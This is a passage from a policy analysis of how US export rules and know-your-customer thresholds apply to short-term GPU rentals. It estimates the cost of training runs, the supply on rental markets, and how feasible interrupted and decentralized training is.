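| B's rentals split equally among five linked data centers | 200 | 3,200,000 | Yes, because the five count as one |
| B's rentals split equally among five unconnected data centers | 200 | 3,200,000 | No |

The rule was clearly written for leases like A's, because the operator knows before it orders the chips that A will use them, and any exporter that asks will know too.

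The export rule handles B's daily rentals from a single data center better than thresholds on total compute do. B would take 579 days to reach Egan and Heim's threshold, which is set at about the size of GPT-4. The export threshold treats B like A, without anyone having to add up B's rentals. But an operator can't get a license in the half hour between an order and the start of a rental, so in most cases it would have to refuse B or offer it fewer GPUs. It can do that only if it already knows where B and its parent are headquartered. The license rule therefore in effect requires sellers of large spot rentals to identify customers before giving them access, a point Commerce's 2024 proposal left open.

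Rentals split among several data centers can be counted together if the sites are "linked" under the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, sites are linked if a network lets them pool their machines, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. A digital connection counts as a link. Five sites that one cloud company runs as a single region would seem to qualify, so B's 200 GPUs in each would count as 1,000. The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might add them together, and whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

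The definition of "linked" seems to describe how operators run their facilities, so it may not cover five sites with five unconnected owners. One could argue that B's own software links the sites if B trains one model across all of them, since they would then exchange data. But each operator would correctly believe that it was supplying 3,200,000 TPP and would not know that the other four were involved. A license requirement that depends on knowledge would therefore be very hard to apply, however "linked" is interpreted.

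A threshold on capacity also misses long training runs on fewer chips, which a threshold on total compute would catch. A company that rents 700 of the example chips has 11,200,000 TPP, which is under the capacity threshold no matter how long the company uses them. At 40 percent of peak speed, 700 chips perform about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, nearly as much as the estimate for GPT-4. The company would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 14 months. Few frontier developers would accept such a slow run, but a regulator who cares about the size of the finished model would want to count total compute as well.

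BIS intends the rule to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may respond by training at home and running their models on rented chips abroad. The threshold makes this plausible because inference is much easier than training to split into small, unconnected rentals. A developer can run many separate copies of a finished model, each on a modest number of GPUs, and the copies don't need to be in the same data center.

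### What an operator has to find out

"Knowledge" has nearly the same meaning in the export regulations as in the 2024 proposal, so deliberately avoiding the facts is no defense. An exporter is judged by what it knows when it ships the chips. This test works well if the data center has already signed a tenant for two years. If the data center rents by the day, its customers may not have signed up yet when the chips ship, and most of the burden passes to the operator under the provision on changes of use.

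The Bureau of Industry and Security requires "robust due diligence" from data centers and chip exporters. They must find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau has a stake in a customer or any control over it, even through other companies. This is broader than the license requirement, which depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. If a Chinese investor holds 10 percent of a firm based and run in Dubai, that stake doesn't trigger the license requirement, but the operator is still supposed to find out about it. The investor would not have counted as a beneficial owner under FinCEN's definition unless they also had substantial control of the firm.

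The words "direct or indirect" extend the rule to access through resellers. If a Singaporean reseller rents 1,000 GPUs from a Japanese data center and passes them on to a Chinese lab, the lab has indirect access, and the reseller's nationality doesn't exempt the arrangement. The data center's operator would need a license if it knew about the lab, or if it had good reason to suspect and chose not to ask. If it asked and was told a convincing lie, the lab would still get the GPUs, but the operator would be in a much better legal position.

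It is less clear whether the reseller would need its own license. The phrase "other party making the transfer" might include it, but a reseller never possesses the chips, and it isn't obvious that passing on a login transfers a chip. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, treated a reseller as a provider with its own duty to identify customers.

One exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips. The rule requires no license for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these harmless to national security. But the same GPUs can run a recommender one day and train a language model the next, and a provider that has promised not to look at its customers' work must rely on what they say they are doing. The provider can write the permitted use into a long lease and occasionally ask for evidence,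 but a customer who rents by the day will have left before anyone asks.

Foreign operators are also hard for US officials to inspect, so BIS relies partly on pressuring their governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, or a lower status in the export control system. It could also add foreign companies to the Entity List, which would require a license for them to receive controlled US goods.

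### When the rule takes effect

The rule took effect on publication, November 19, 2026. Whether it applies depends on where the customer or its parent is headquartered, not on where the data center is. Two press reports differ from the rule's text. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gave the rule a start date 90 days away. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain licenses, and described the control as one on data centers in embargoed countries.

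Data centers that were already supplying significant compute to covered companies before publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Certain shipments that were on their way when the rule came out have a 30-day allowance, which ends on December 21, 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule, but companies have to comply with it in the meantime.

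A data center that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions", which is surprisingly mild compared with the usual penalties for an export violation. This may reflect a long-standing difficulty with export controls: a data center that only continues to serve a customer hasn't exported anything. BIS can refuse it more chips, which is serious for a company that has to replace its hardware every few years but matters much less to an operator that plans to run its current GPUs until they wear out.

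BIS also makes claims in the rule about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls these claims significant but contestable, and any operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions has an interest in contesting them.

The rule has already affected long contracts. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or canceled since the rule came out.

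### The bills in Congress

Congress could let the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly, rather than through controls on the chip. The Remote Access Security Act would do this by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute Commerce relied on in November, to cover remote access as well as exports. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

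The bill defines remote access broadly, as use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. It would let Commerce require a license for the rental itself, without having to argue that a new customer amounts to a transfer of the chip. The license requirement could probably cover GPUs in Virginia as well as GPUs in Japan. Commerce would decide how much compute should require a license, so whoever wrote the regulations would have to deal with a buyer who splits an order among five unconnected sellers.

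Members of Congress have also put forward a Cloud Security Act and, in 2026, a House draft on KYC checks by cloud companies. A KYC statute would give customer identification its own legal basis, whereas Commerce's account proposal relies on emergency powers. The statute could also require companies to identify American customers, which neither that proposal nor the export rule does.

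## How much short-term rental a large training run would take

Sellers can do little with a threshold in FLOP until someone converts it into chips, hours and dollars. The conversion also shows which training runs the short-term rental market could supply, and so which buyers a know-your-customer rule could miss.

### From FLOP to dollars

Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, according to *ShuntServe* (2026), a paper on running language models on interruptible cloud machines. At 40 percent of that peak, one H100 performs

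989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP an hour.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, therefore takes about 70 million GPU-hours. To finish in 90 days (2,160 hours), a developer would need about 32,500 H100s running continuously.

The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. Dividing that by 16 bits gives a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, or 2.3 times the H100's speed.

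The table uses a price of $2.74 per GPU-hour for the H100, the mid-October level of an index of actual transactions at specialist GPU clouds, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For the B200, it uses $6.62, the early December level of SemiAnalysis' index, as reported by Сизов (2026) in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article.

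| Training run | H100-hours | H100s for 90 days | Cost on H100s | B200-hours | B200s for 90 days | Cost on B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 70.2 million | 32,500 | $192 million | 30.9 million | 14,300 | $204 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7.02 million | 3,250 | $19.2 million | 3.09 million | 1,430 | $20.4 million |
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,200 | 33 | $192,000 | 30,900 | 14 | $204,000 |

The dollar figures are rough. The median advertised H100 rate in the same October week was $3.53 per GPU-hour, which would raise the cost of the largest run to $248 million. AWS listed its eight-GPU H100 machine at $55.04 an hour in September, or $6.88 per GPU, according to *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on AI tools for scientists that surveys rental costs. At that rate, the same run would cost $483 million.

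The hours are uncertain too. If the developer achieves only 30 percent of peak speed, 10^26 FLOP takes 94 million H100-hours instead of 70 million. The table also covers only the final run. If Egan and Heim are right that trials and restarts bring the total to two to four times the final run's compute, the developer of a 10^26 model rents 140 to 280 million H100-hours.

### What the short-term market has to sell

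Nobody publishes the total supply of GPUs for short-term rental. When the CFTC requested comments on compute futures in August 2026, it asked how much capacity is traded in each kind of rental, how many parties trade it, and how to estimate the supply available for delivery.

The same document quotes Federico Bandi's calculation that the AI chips installed at the end of 2025 could provide services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. A $192 million training run is less than 0.05 percent of even the lower figure. But Bandi's estimate includes every chip, even those that companies keep for themselves or have promised to a customer for years, and the capacity on sale by the day is much smaller.

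Hyperbolic, one venue for short-term rental, finds customers for the idle GPUs of about 30 specialist clouds. Its founder, Jasper Zhang, says that roughly $200 million of GPU capacity connects to its software each year, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Hyperbolic's $30M Bet That GPU Capacity Becomes a Traded Market* (2026). At $2.74 an hour, that would buy 73 million H100-hours, or about 8,300 H100s running all year. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would need nearly four times what Hyperbolic could supply in that time. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would need 39 percent of that supply, and one of 10^23 FLOP would need less than half a percent.

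This probably overstates Hyperbolic's spot supply, since the company also arranges longer reservations and its spot pricing is only planned. But more than 300 providers sell GPU capacity, and Hyperbolic works with about a tenth of them. If the rest offered as much on average, which is a guess, the 10^26 run would take about two fifths of the combined supply for three months.

AWS lets a customer hold at most 2,048 H100s through Capacity Blocks. That many could perform 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and would reach 10^25 FLOP after 143 days. The 32,500 H100s needed for a 10^26 FLOP run are about sixteen times the limit.

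The interruptible tier is even less promising. *ShuntServe* describes six days of monitoring in one AWS region in March 2026. H100s were available there 28.64 percent of the time, and the researchers could never get a B200. Supply and prices on marketplaces also fluctuate. *Deadline-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Fine-Tuning with Spot Market Predictions* (2025) includes ten days of data on A100s, the H100's predecessor, at the GPU marketplace Vast.ai. The number available kept changing, and the median price was about 60 percent of the 90th-percentile price.

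The availability of rental GPUs also changed a great deal during 2026. In the spring, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to trying to buy drugs. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported that "GPU supply has gone to zero." Two months later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported talk of "a sudden overhang of supply". Brokers said in December that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to and no longer needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. A buyer who had no chance of assembling 3,000 GPUs in September might therefore manage it in December, by renting from companies that do not normally rent out GPUs.

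### Would the purchase move the price?

The November export rule offers a rough test of the reverse case, because it freed capacity by pushing Chinese customers out of foreign data centers. Сизов reports that Finn Puklovski (Фінн Пукловскі), who runs the GPU cloud General Compute, estimated that perhaps one gigawatt would return to the market. If an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a gigawatt would power about 700,000 of them, more than twenty times what the 10^26 run needs. Yet the index company Ornn saw only a small, one-time dip in on-demand prices, and another, Silicon Data, saw no effect on demand.

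This test has weaknesses. The gigawatt is one executive's guess, and much of the capacity may not have come back yet, since existing data centers have until February to get a license. Price reports also conflict. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes SpaceX cutting its price for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from $15.50 to about $11. But Ornn's B200 price rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December, and SemiAnalysis' rose from $5.52 to $6.62.

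With indexes this far apart, one buyer's effect would be hard to pick out. Prices also jump for ordinary reasons. Ornn's H100 price rose 22 percent in the month to September 7, from $2.69 to $3.28. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, linked the rise to companies that couldn't get newer chips. Dina (2026) points out in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that two companies can pay very different rates for identical capacity without either knowing.

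Renting 32,500 GPUs mainly from day-rental venues would probably push up prices there, because none of the venues seems to have that many. Renting 3,250 might not raise prices. In either case, a regulator couldn't tell from the price who was buying and would still have to ask the sellers.

Individual sellers are more likely to notice. If the developer of a 10^26 model divides its rentals equally among ten companies, each company has a customer renting 3,250 H100s and paying about $19 million over three months. Most would know that customer well. If the developer of a 10^25 model does the same, each company has a customer renting 325 GPUs for $1.9 million, which is good business but not unusual.

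Using several sellers isn't suspicious in itself. Nexithon Technologies gives the example of a team that needs 128 H100s for six weeks and has to negotiate with several providers. Paying extra for a short commitment isn't suspicious either. CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud company, charges about $40 million per megawatt-year on commitments of three to six months, while five-year contracts elsewhere cost $9.7 million to $18.7 million, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026). The long contract is clearly better for a company that trains models year after year, but a company that needs chips for 90 days would pay five to nine times as much in total if it signed for five years, unless it could rent out the remaining time.

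### What each trigger records

The choice of trigger matters when a buyer rents 1,000 H100s through 90 consecutive one-day orders. Each order is for 24,000 GPU-hours and costs about $66,000. In total, the buyer uses 2.16 million GPU-hours, or about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and pays $5.9 million.

The table compares this buyer with one who signs a single 90-day lease for the same chips, and with one who rents 100 GPUs a day from each of ten sellers. The 10^24 threshold is only for illustration.

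| What someone compares with the threshold | Compute recorded | Passes 10^23 | Passes 10^24 | Passes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order, for one 90-day lease | 3.1 × 10^24 | At signing | At signing | Never |
| Each daily order at one seller | 3.4 × 10^22 | Never | Never | Never |
| Each daily order at one of ten sellers | 3.4 × 10^21 | Never | Never | Never |
| The customer's total at one seller | 3.1 × 10^24 | Day 3 | Day 30 | Never |
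| The customer's total at each of ten sellers | 3.1 × 10^23 | Day 30 | Never | Never |
| The customer's total across all ten sellers | 3.1 × 10^24 | Day 3 | Day 30 | Never |

Whether an order-size rule applies depends on which rental product the seller offers. If the buyer rented by the week, each order would come to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP and exceed the lowest threshold.

If the buyer uses one seller, which adds up the customer's total use, and the threshold is 10^24, the buyer has used the GPUs for 29 days before the rule applies. If the buyer uses ten sellers, lowering the threshold to 10^23 helps, because all ten then identify the customer on day 30, even if none of them knows about the others.

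In the last column, by contrast, the buyer stays below 10^25 under every method of counting, because it hasn't used that much compute. A regulator who wants to hear about a run of this size would need a lower threshold, because better aggregation would still leave the total below 10^25.

All of these totals depend on the sellers' records being accurate. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to their customers. They rate the method's effectiveness as medium and describe the access it requires as relatively invasive.

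### How far scale protects the rules

Many supporters of compute rules would reply that these examples don't matter much, because nobody can train a frontier model without becoming a very large customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes this case, noting that developers train the most advanced models in data centers with tens of thousands of AI chips, so rules for compute providers can concentrate on a few customers whose workloads cost "tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more".

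Short-term rental would do little to help a developer avoid know-your-customer rules for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, provided the rules count each customer's total purchases and set the threshold low enough to catch a tenth of the run. No venue described here could supply the whole run, and a developer who split it among ten sellers would still be a major customer of each.

Scale gives less protection at 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. The run costs about $19 million, and Hyperbolic alone might be able to supply it if other customers gave up their GPUs. A single seller would see a large customer, but a buyer who split the run among ten sellers might look fairly ordinary to each. At 10^23 FLOP, scale gives no protection. A buyer could finish the run in three days on 1,000 H100s, and the team with 128 GPUs for six weeks already uses about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

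Even if customers bought all of Hyperbolic's $200 million of yearly capacity, at most about 1,040 of them could each use 10^23 FLOP in a year, and at most ten could each use 10^25. Zhang says about 250,000 developers use the platform, so a threshold of 10^23 at one seller would exempt nearly all customers. Heim and colleagues were considering much larger workloads, but their point about sparing ordinary customers seems to hold well below the frontier. However, the customers who cross the 10^23 threshold are mostly unremarkable startups and laboratories, so the provider has to check each one to find the few that matter.

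### Better chips and cheaper training

Newer chips reduce the number of GPUs a buyer needs. The 10^26 run takes 14,300 B200s instead of 32,500 H100s, or about 7,100 B200s if the developer can train with 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed. A limit set in GPUs or GPU-hours therefore allows more computation as chips improve and would need adjusting for each new one, unlike a limit set in FLOP. A customer with 2,048 B200s in AWS Capacity Blocks would reach 10^25 FLOP in 63 days, compared with 143 days for the same number of H100s. The planned futures in CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) have the same weakness, since the contract size is 730 GPU-hours for either chip.

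However, newer chips have not made training much cheaper for renters. At the prices in the first table, 10^18 FLOP at 16-bit precision costs $1.92 on an H100 and $2.04 on a B200. A buyer who rents newer chips needs fewer of them, and so is harder to spot by chip count, but still has to spend about as much.

Better training methods are a bigger problem, because they reduce the FLOP needed as well. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over three years, and 10^23 in ten. Whether this undermines the argument from scale depends on what the rules are for. If a government wants to know who is training the most capable models of the day, it can keep watching the largest customers, since frontier developers will probably keep spending as much as they can. If it is worried about one particular capability,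 such as help with building a weapon, the necessary purchase shrinks every year until it is no larger than an ordinary customer's. Egan and Heim would lower the threshold as this happens, which works until the threshold is low enough to cover ordinary customers.

### Uses that were never large

Some worrying uses already require relatively little compute. Executive Order 14110 set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Renting H100s for a training run of that size would cost $192,000, which a small company or a well-funded laboratory could afford.

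Fine-tuning an existing model takes less again. A common approximation puts training compute at six operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) per token, a token being a word or part of one. Fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters on a billion tokens would then take

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP,

which is about 1,700 H100-hours and costs around $4,700. The buyer in the daily-rental example uses that much in under two hours. More than 40,000 customers could each buy as much from Hyperbolic's yearly capacity, so a threshold low enough to catch this job would take in a great many people with no connection to anything dangerous.

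Running a finished model needs few chips at a time. At 16 bits per parameter, the same Llama model takes up about 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy fits on two eight-GPU machines. Renting both costs about $1,050 a day. In 90 days at 40 percent of peak, the customer would use at most 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half the lowest threshold in the tables. Under Commerce's proposed account rule, the provider would still record a foreign customer's name on the first day, because the rule applies however much the customer rents.

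## Whether one model can be trained on interrupted and scattered rentals

A thousand one-day rentals can supply as many FLOP as one long lease, but a developer can't necessarily use them to train the same model. Rented machines may become unavailable partway through training, and machines at different sites exchange data much more slowly than machines in one building.

Interrupted and scattered rentals are both a problem because the GPUs in a normal training run wait for one another at every step, so one failed chip or slow link holds up the rest. Even companies with stable clusters have had to cope with interruptions. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s.

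### What an interruption costs

The usual remedy is a checkpoint, a saved copy of everything needed to resume training. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) lists its contents as the model's parameters, the step number and the state of the optimizer, which is the running statistics the training algorithm keeps for each parameter. After a failure, the developer loads the last checkpoint and repeats only the work done since.

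Frequent saving wastes time on saves, and infrequent saving wastes time on repeated work. If a save takes time s, the developer saves at intervals of T, and interruptions come every M on average, then

share of time lost ≈ s/T + T/(2M).

The second term has a 2 in it because an interruption comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when T = √(2sM). With a 5-minute save and 10 hours between interruptions, the best interval is √(2 × 5 × 600), or about 77 minutes. Saving then takes about 6.5 percent of the time and repeated work another 6.5 percent, for a loss of 13 percent. Reloading the checkpoint and finding replacement machines add to this loss.

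Faster saves greatly reduce the loss. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for a save to under 10 seconds on models of up to 40 billion parameters. With a 10-second save, the same rule gives an interval of 14 minutes between saves and a loss of 2.4 percent.

Company B loses less time than the formula predicts because it knows when each one-day rental will end. It can save its progress just beforehand and repeat no work. If saving and restarting take half an hour in all, B loses about 2 percent of each day.

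Moving to a different seller each day would lose more time, because the checkpoint has to move too. The checkpoint for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters is 180 gigabytes, according to *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (2025). That is about 14 bytes per parameter, so the checkpoint for a 405-billion-parameter model would be about 5.7 terabytes. Transferring it would take 76 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and more than 12 hours at 1 gigabit per second. A buyer training a large model this way therefore has a good engineering reason to stay with one seller, and that would also make it easiest for the seller to add up the rentals.

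### When machines come and go

The interruptible tier is much harder to use because the risk of interruption grows with the number of machines. If a provider takes back each machine once a day on average, a run on 100 machines is interrupted about every 14 minutes. If each save takes 5 minutes, the formula gives a loss of over 80 percent. The formula is only an approximation and is unreliable at losses this high, but the run would clearly make very little progress.

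Researchers have therefore looked for ways to carry on without restarting the whole job. *Varuna* (Athlur, Saran and colleagues, 2021) trained models with billions of parameters on ordinary cloud machines with ordinary networking, rearranging the work to fit whatever machines were available. Its largest test model had 200 billion parameters and ran on low-priority machines at about a fifth of the normal price. Bamboo (2023) had each machine duplicate some of its neighbor's work when it would otherwise be idle, so that it could take over if the neighbor was lost. Its developers reported 3.7 times the training speed of ordinary checkpointing on interruptible machines, and costs 2.4 times lower than on uninterruptible ones. Oobleck, from the same year, worked out in advance how to divide a model among different numbers of machines and kept several copies of it running. All three projects tested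 methods, and none produced a leading model.

Later systems are designed to use the slow link to storage as little as possible. *Diving into 3D Parallelism* proposes that a restarted job copy most of what it needs from machines that are still running, because links between training machines are typically about ten times faster than links to the storage server.

Google has gone further and largely stopped keeping all the chips synchronized. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A failure stops one learner while the others continue, and the stopped learner catches up when it returns. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds. With eight learners, 88 percent of the chips' time was productive,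 compared with 58 percent for conventional training that could shrink and regrow around a failure and 27 percent for conventional training that couldn't. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens under these simulated failures, scored about the same on standard tests as one trained conventionally. The experiments used only thousands of real chips, so the result is better evidence about the algorithm than about running a million chips.

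In another experiment, closer to short-term rental, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four learners that were always present and added others for part of the run, to imitate spare capacity that appears at night. With four extra learners, their method took 25 percent less time, while conventional training saved no time because it took so long to bring the added learners up to date. With twelve extra learners, their method took 38 percent less time and conventional training took 20 percent less. A developer that added short rentals to a long lease would be doing much the same thing, though the experimenters owned all the chips.

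### Getting by on slow links

Suppose two sites each hold a copy of a 10-billion-parameter model and train it on different data. After each step, they need to average their gradients, the corrections each has computed for every parameter. At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradients come to 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, which takes 160 seconds to send over a link of 1 gigabit per second. A common averaging method moves about twice as much data. If the computation for a step takes 10 seconds and sending the gradients takes 160, the GPUs sit idle 94 percent of the time. A model as big as DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years to train this way at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

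DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the exchange much less frequent. Each site trains its own copy for, say, 500 steps, then calculates how much its parameters have changed from the shared starting point. The sites average these changes, treat the average as one large gradient, and use it to update the shared model, from which they all start again. The message is as big as before, so the exchange still takes 160 seconds, but spread over 500 steps that is 0.32 seconds a step, and the GPUs in the example are idle about 3 percent of the time.

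The saving makes training less efficient because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI describes the efficiency loss from training separately for 500 steps as small but notes that it grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight is like training with two thirds of the compute, and a naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times the FLOP of a centralized run. The loss may be shrinking, since Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that eight learners matched conventional training on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

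Developers also make the messages smaller. They round the numbers to fewer bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later. They can also send the model piece by piece while the GPUs keep working. With such methods, eight data centers would need links of 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198, according to simulations that Douillard (2026) describes in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a Google DeepMind blog post.

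### The largest runs so far

In late 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 14 machines with eight H100s each. This was the first well-known test of these ideas on a model of that size. The machines worked separately for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then spent about 8 minutes synchronizing.

The table compares it with later runs. The FLOP totals for Consilience, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B use the same approximation as before, six operations per parameter per token.

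| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | Who supplied the machines | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants, up to 112 H100s | Computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | Not given |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone who joined; up to 20 at a time, with at least eight B200s each | Computing 94.5% of the time |
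| Google's test (2026) | 12 billion | Not given | Unknown | Google, in four US regions | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronization |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 63% of a centralized H100 run |

The last column mixes different measures. For INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, it gives the share of time the GPUs spent computing rather than waiting, which doesn't account for any loss in model quality. For Pluralis-8B, it compares the tokens processed per unit of computing power.

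In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), participants exchanged updates after every 30 steps. The updates were compressed more than 146-fold, so 20 minutes of training needed only 70 seconds of communication. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 percent. Covenant-72B did slightly worse on some other tests, and Llama 2, which dates from 2023, is well behind the current frontier.

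Lidin and colleagues describe the connections as ordinary internet links, with at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Those speeds are hard to reconcile with their other figures. A compressed update for this model is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload at 110 megabits per second, and each participant also has to download everyone else's. The real links were probably several times faster, which is easy to provide in a data center but difficult in many homes.

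A large distributed run doesn't guarantee a good model. In the same comparison, Consilience's published checkpoint scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, about the same as random guessing, even though the run used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1.

Pluralis-8B is smaller than the others but was trained on the worst machines. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven consecutive stages, so that a consumer GPU needed to hold only one of them, and compressed the signals between stages about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the training loss (a measure of the model's errors) stayed close to that of a centralized run. In smaller tests, training got worse only when fewer than about 85 percent of the machines took part in the averaging.

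All of this is far below the scale of frontier training. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times more than Covenant-72B. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which it labels speculative, is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Both models came out in 2025, and frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. If that has continued, the largest runs now use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, closer to ten thousand times as much as Covenant-72B.

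Epoch AI found in December 2025 that decentralized runs had been growing much faster than frontier runs, at about twentyfold a year since 2020, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. But from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B in the table, total compute grew eightfold in about 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year, which is no faster than the frontier.

Epoch AI also doubts that the trend will last, but its reasons are money and hardware rather than slow links. It considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but thinks decentralized projects are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. For comparison, folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. At that speed, 100 days of training would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, well short of today's frontier but twice the EU's threshold.

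### Volunteers, company data centers and rented machines

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between training by large cloud companies across several of their own clusters and joint training by communities over the internet. A buyer who rents GPUs by the day from many sellers fits neither category, and none of the runs in the table tested that case.

Training on rented GPUs is in some ways easier than training on volunteers' GPUs. Covenant-72B accepted updates from strangers, so its developers needed software to check that each update improved the model and that no participant was copying another's work. A renter who controls all the machines can mostly skip these checks. The renter can also choose the same GPU everywhere, while Pluralis had to accept whatever people owned.

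A project that runs on borrowed GPUs can tolerate 63 percent efficiency, but at that rate a renter who pays by the hour would face a bill nearly 60 percent higher than at full efficiency.

Google's 12-billion-parameter test used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second between regions, which Douillard describes as achievable with existing connections between data centers. This is encouraging for people renting from established providers. However, Google controlled all the chips in its test. A renter with five unrelated sellers depends on five different networks and has to rebuild part of the system each time a rental ends.

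Model size also matters because, in DiLoCo and similar methods, each site holds a complete copy of the model. At 14 bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 14 terabytes during training, which would fill the memory of 175 H100s before any computation began. Moving some of this data to ordinary memory would reduce the number of GPUs, but each site would still need a substantial cluster with fast internal links. Pluralis's method avoids this by dividing the model between machines, though nobody has shown it working on a model near that size.

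Some of Covenant-72B's participants probably rented their machines, since few people own eight B200s. At least 70 participants contributed during the run. A seller that checked one of them would have found a customer with a handful of GPUs and no hidden employer. KYC rules assume that an identifiable customer is behind the rentals, but an open run like this may have only many separate participants and the organization that coordinates them.

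### Reinforcement learning is easier to divide

After the main training run, developers often improve a model by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Only the adjustment needs tightly linked GPUs. Separate machines can generate the attempts, each receiving a copy of the model and sending back the text it produces.

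A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so sending out its new parameters over a link of 1 gigabit per second takes about eight and a half minutes. Developers avoid this delay by letting the generating machines use a slightly old version, often two to five updates behind.

Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by further training an existing 32-billion-parameter model on attempts generated by more than 800 scattered machines. Epoch AI reports that generating the attempts took four times as much compute as training on them, so about 80 percent of the work was easy to divide. Scattered machines still may not be the best choice for a developer with other options. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

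To a compute provider, the machines generating training data look like any other customer's machines running a finished model. A model of this size fits on a single H100, so the rentals can be very small. A rule aimed at the training cluster would have covered at most a fifth of the compute used in INTELLECT-2. The EU's approach handles this better because the developer must count the compute used to generate training data.

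### Rules that look for one large cluster

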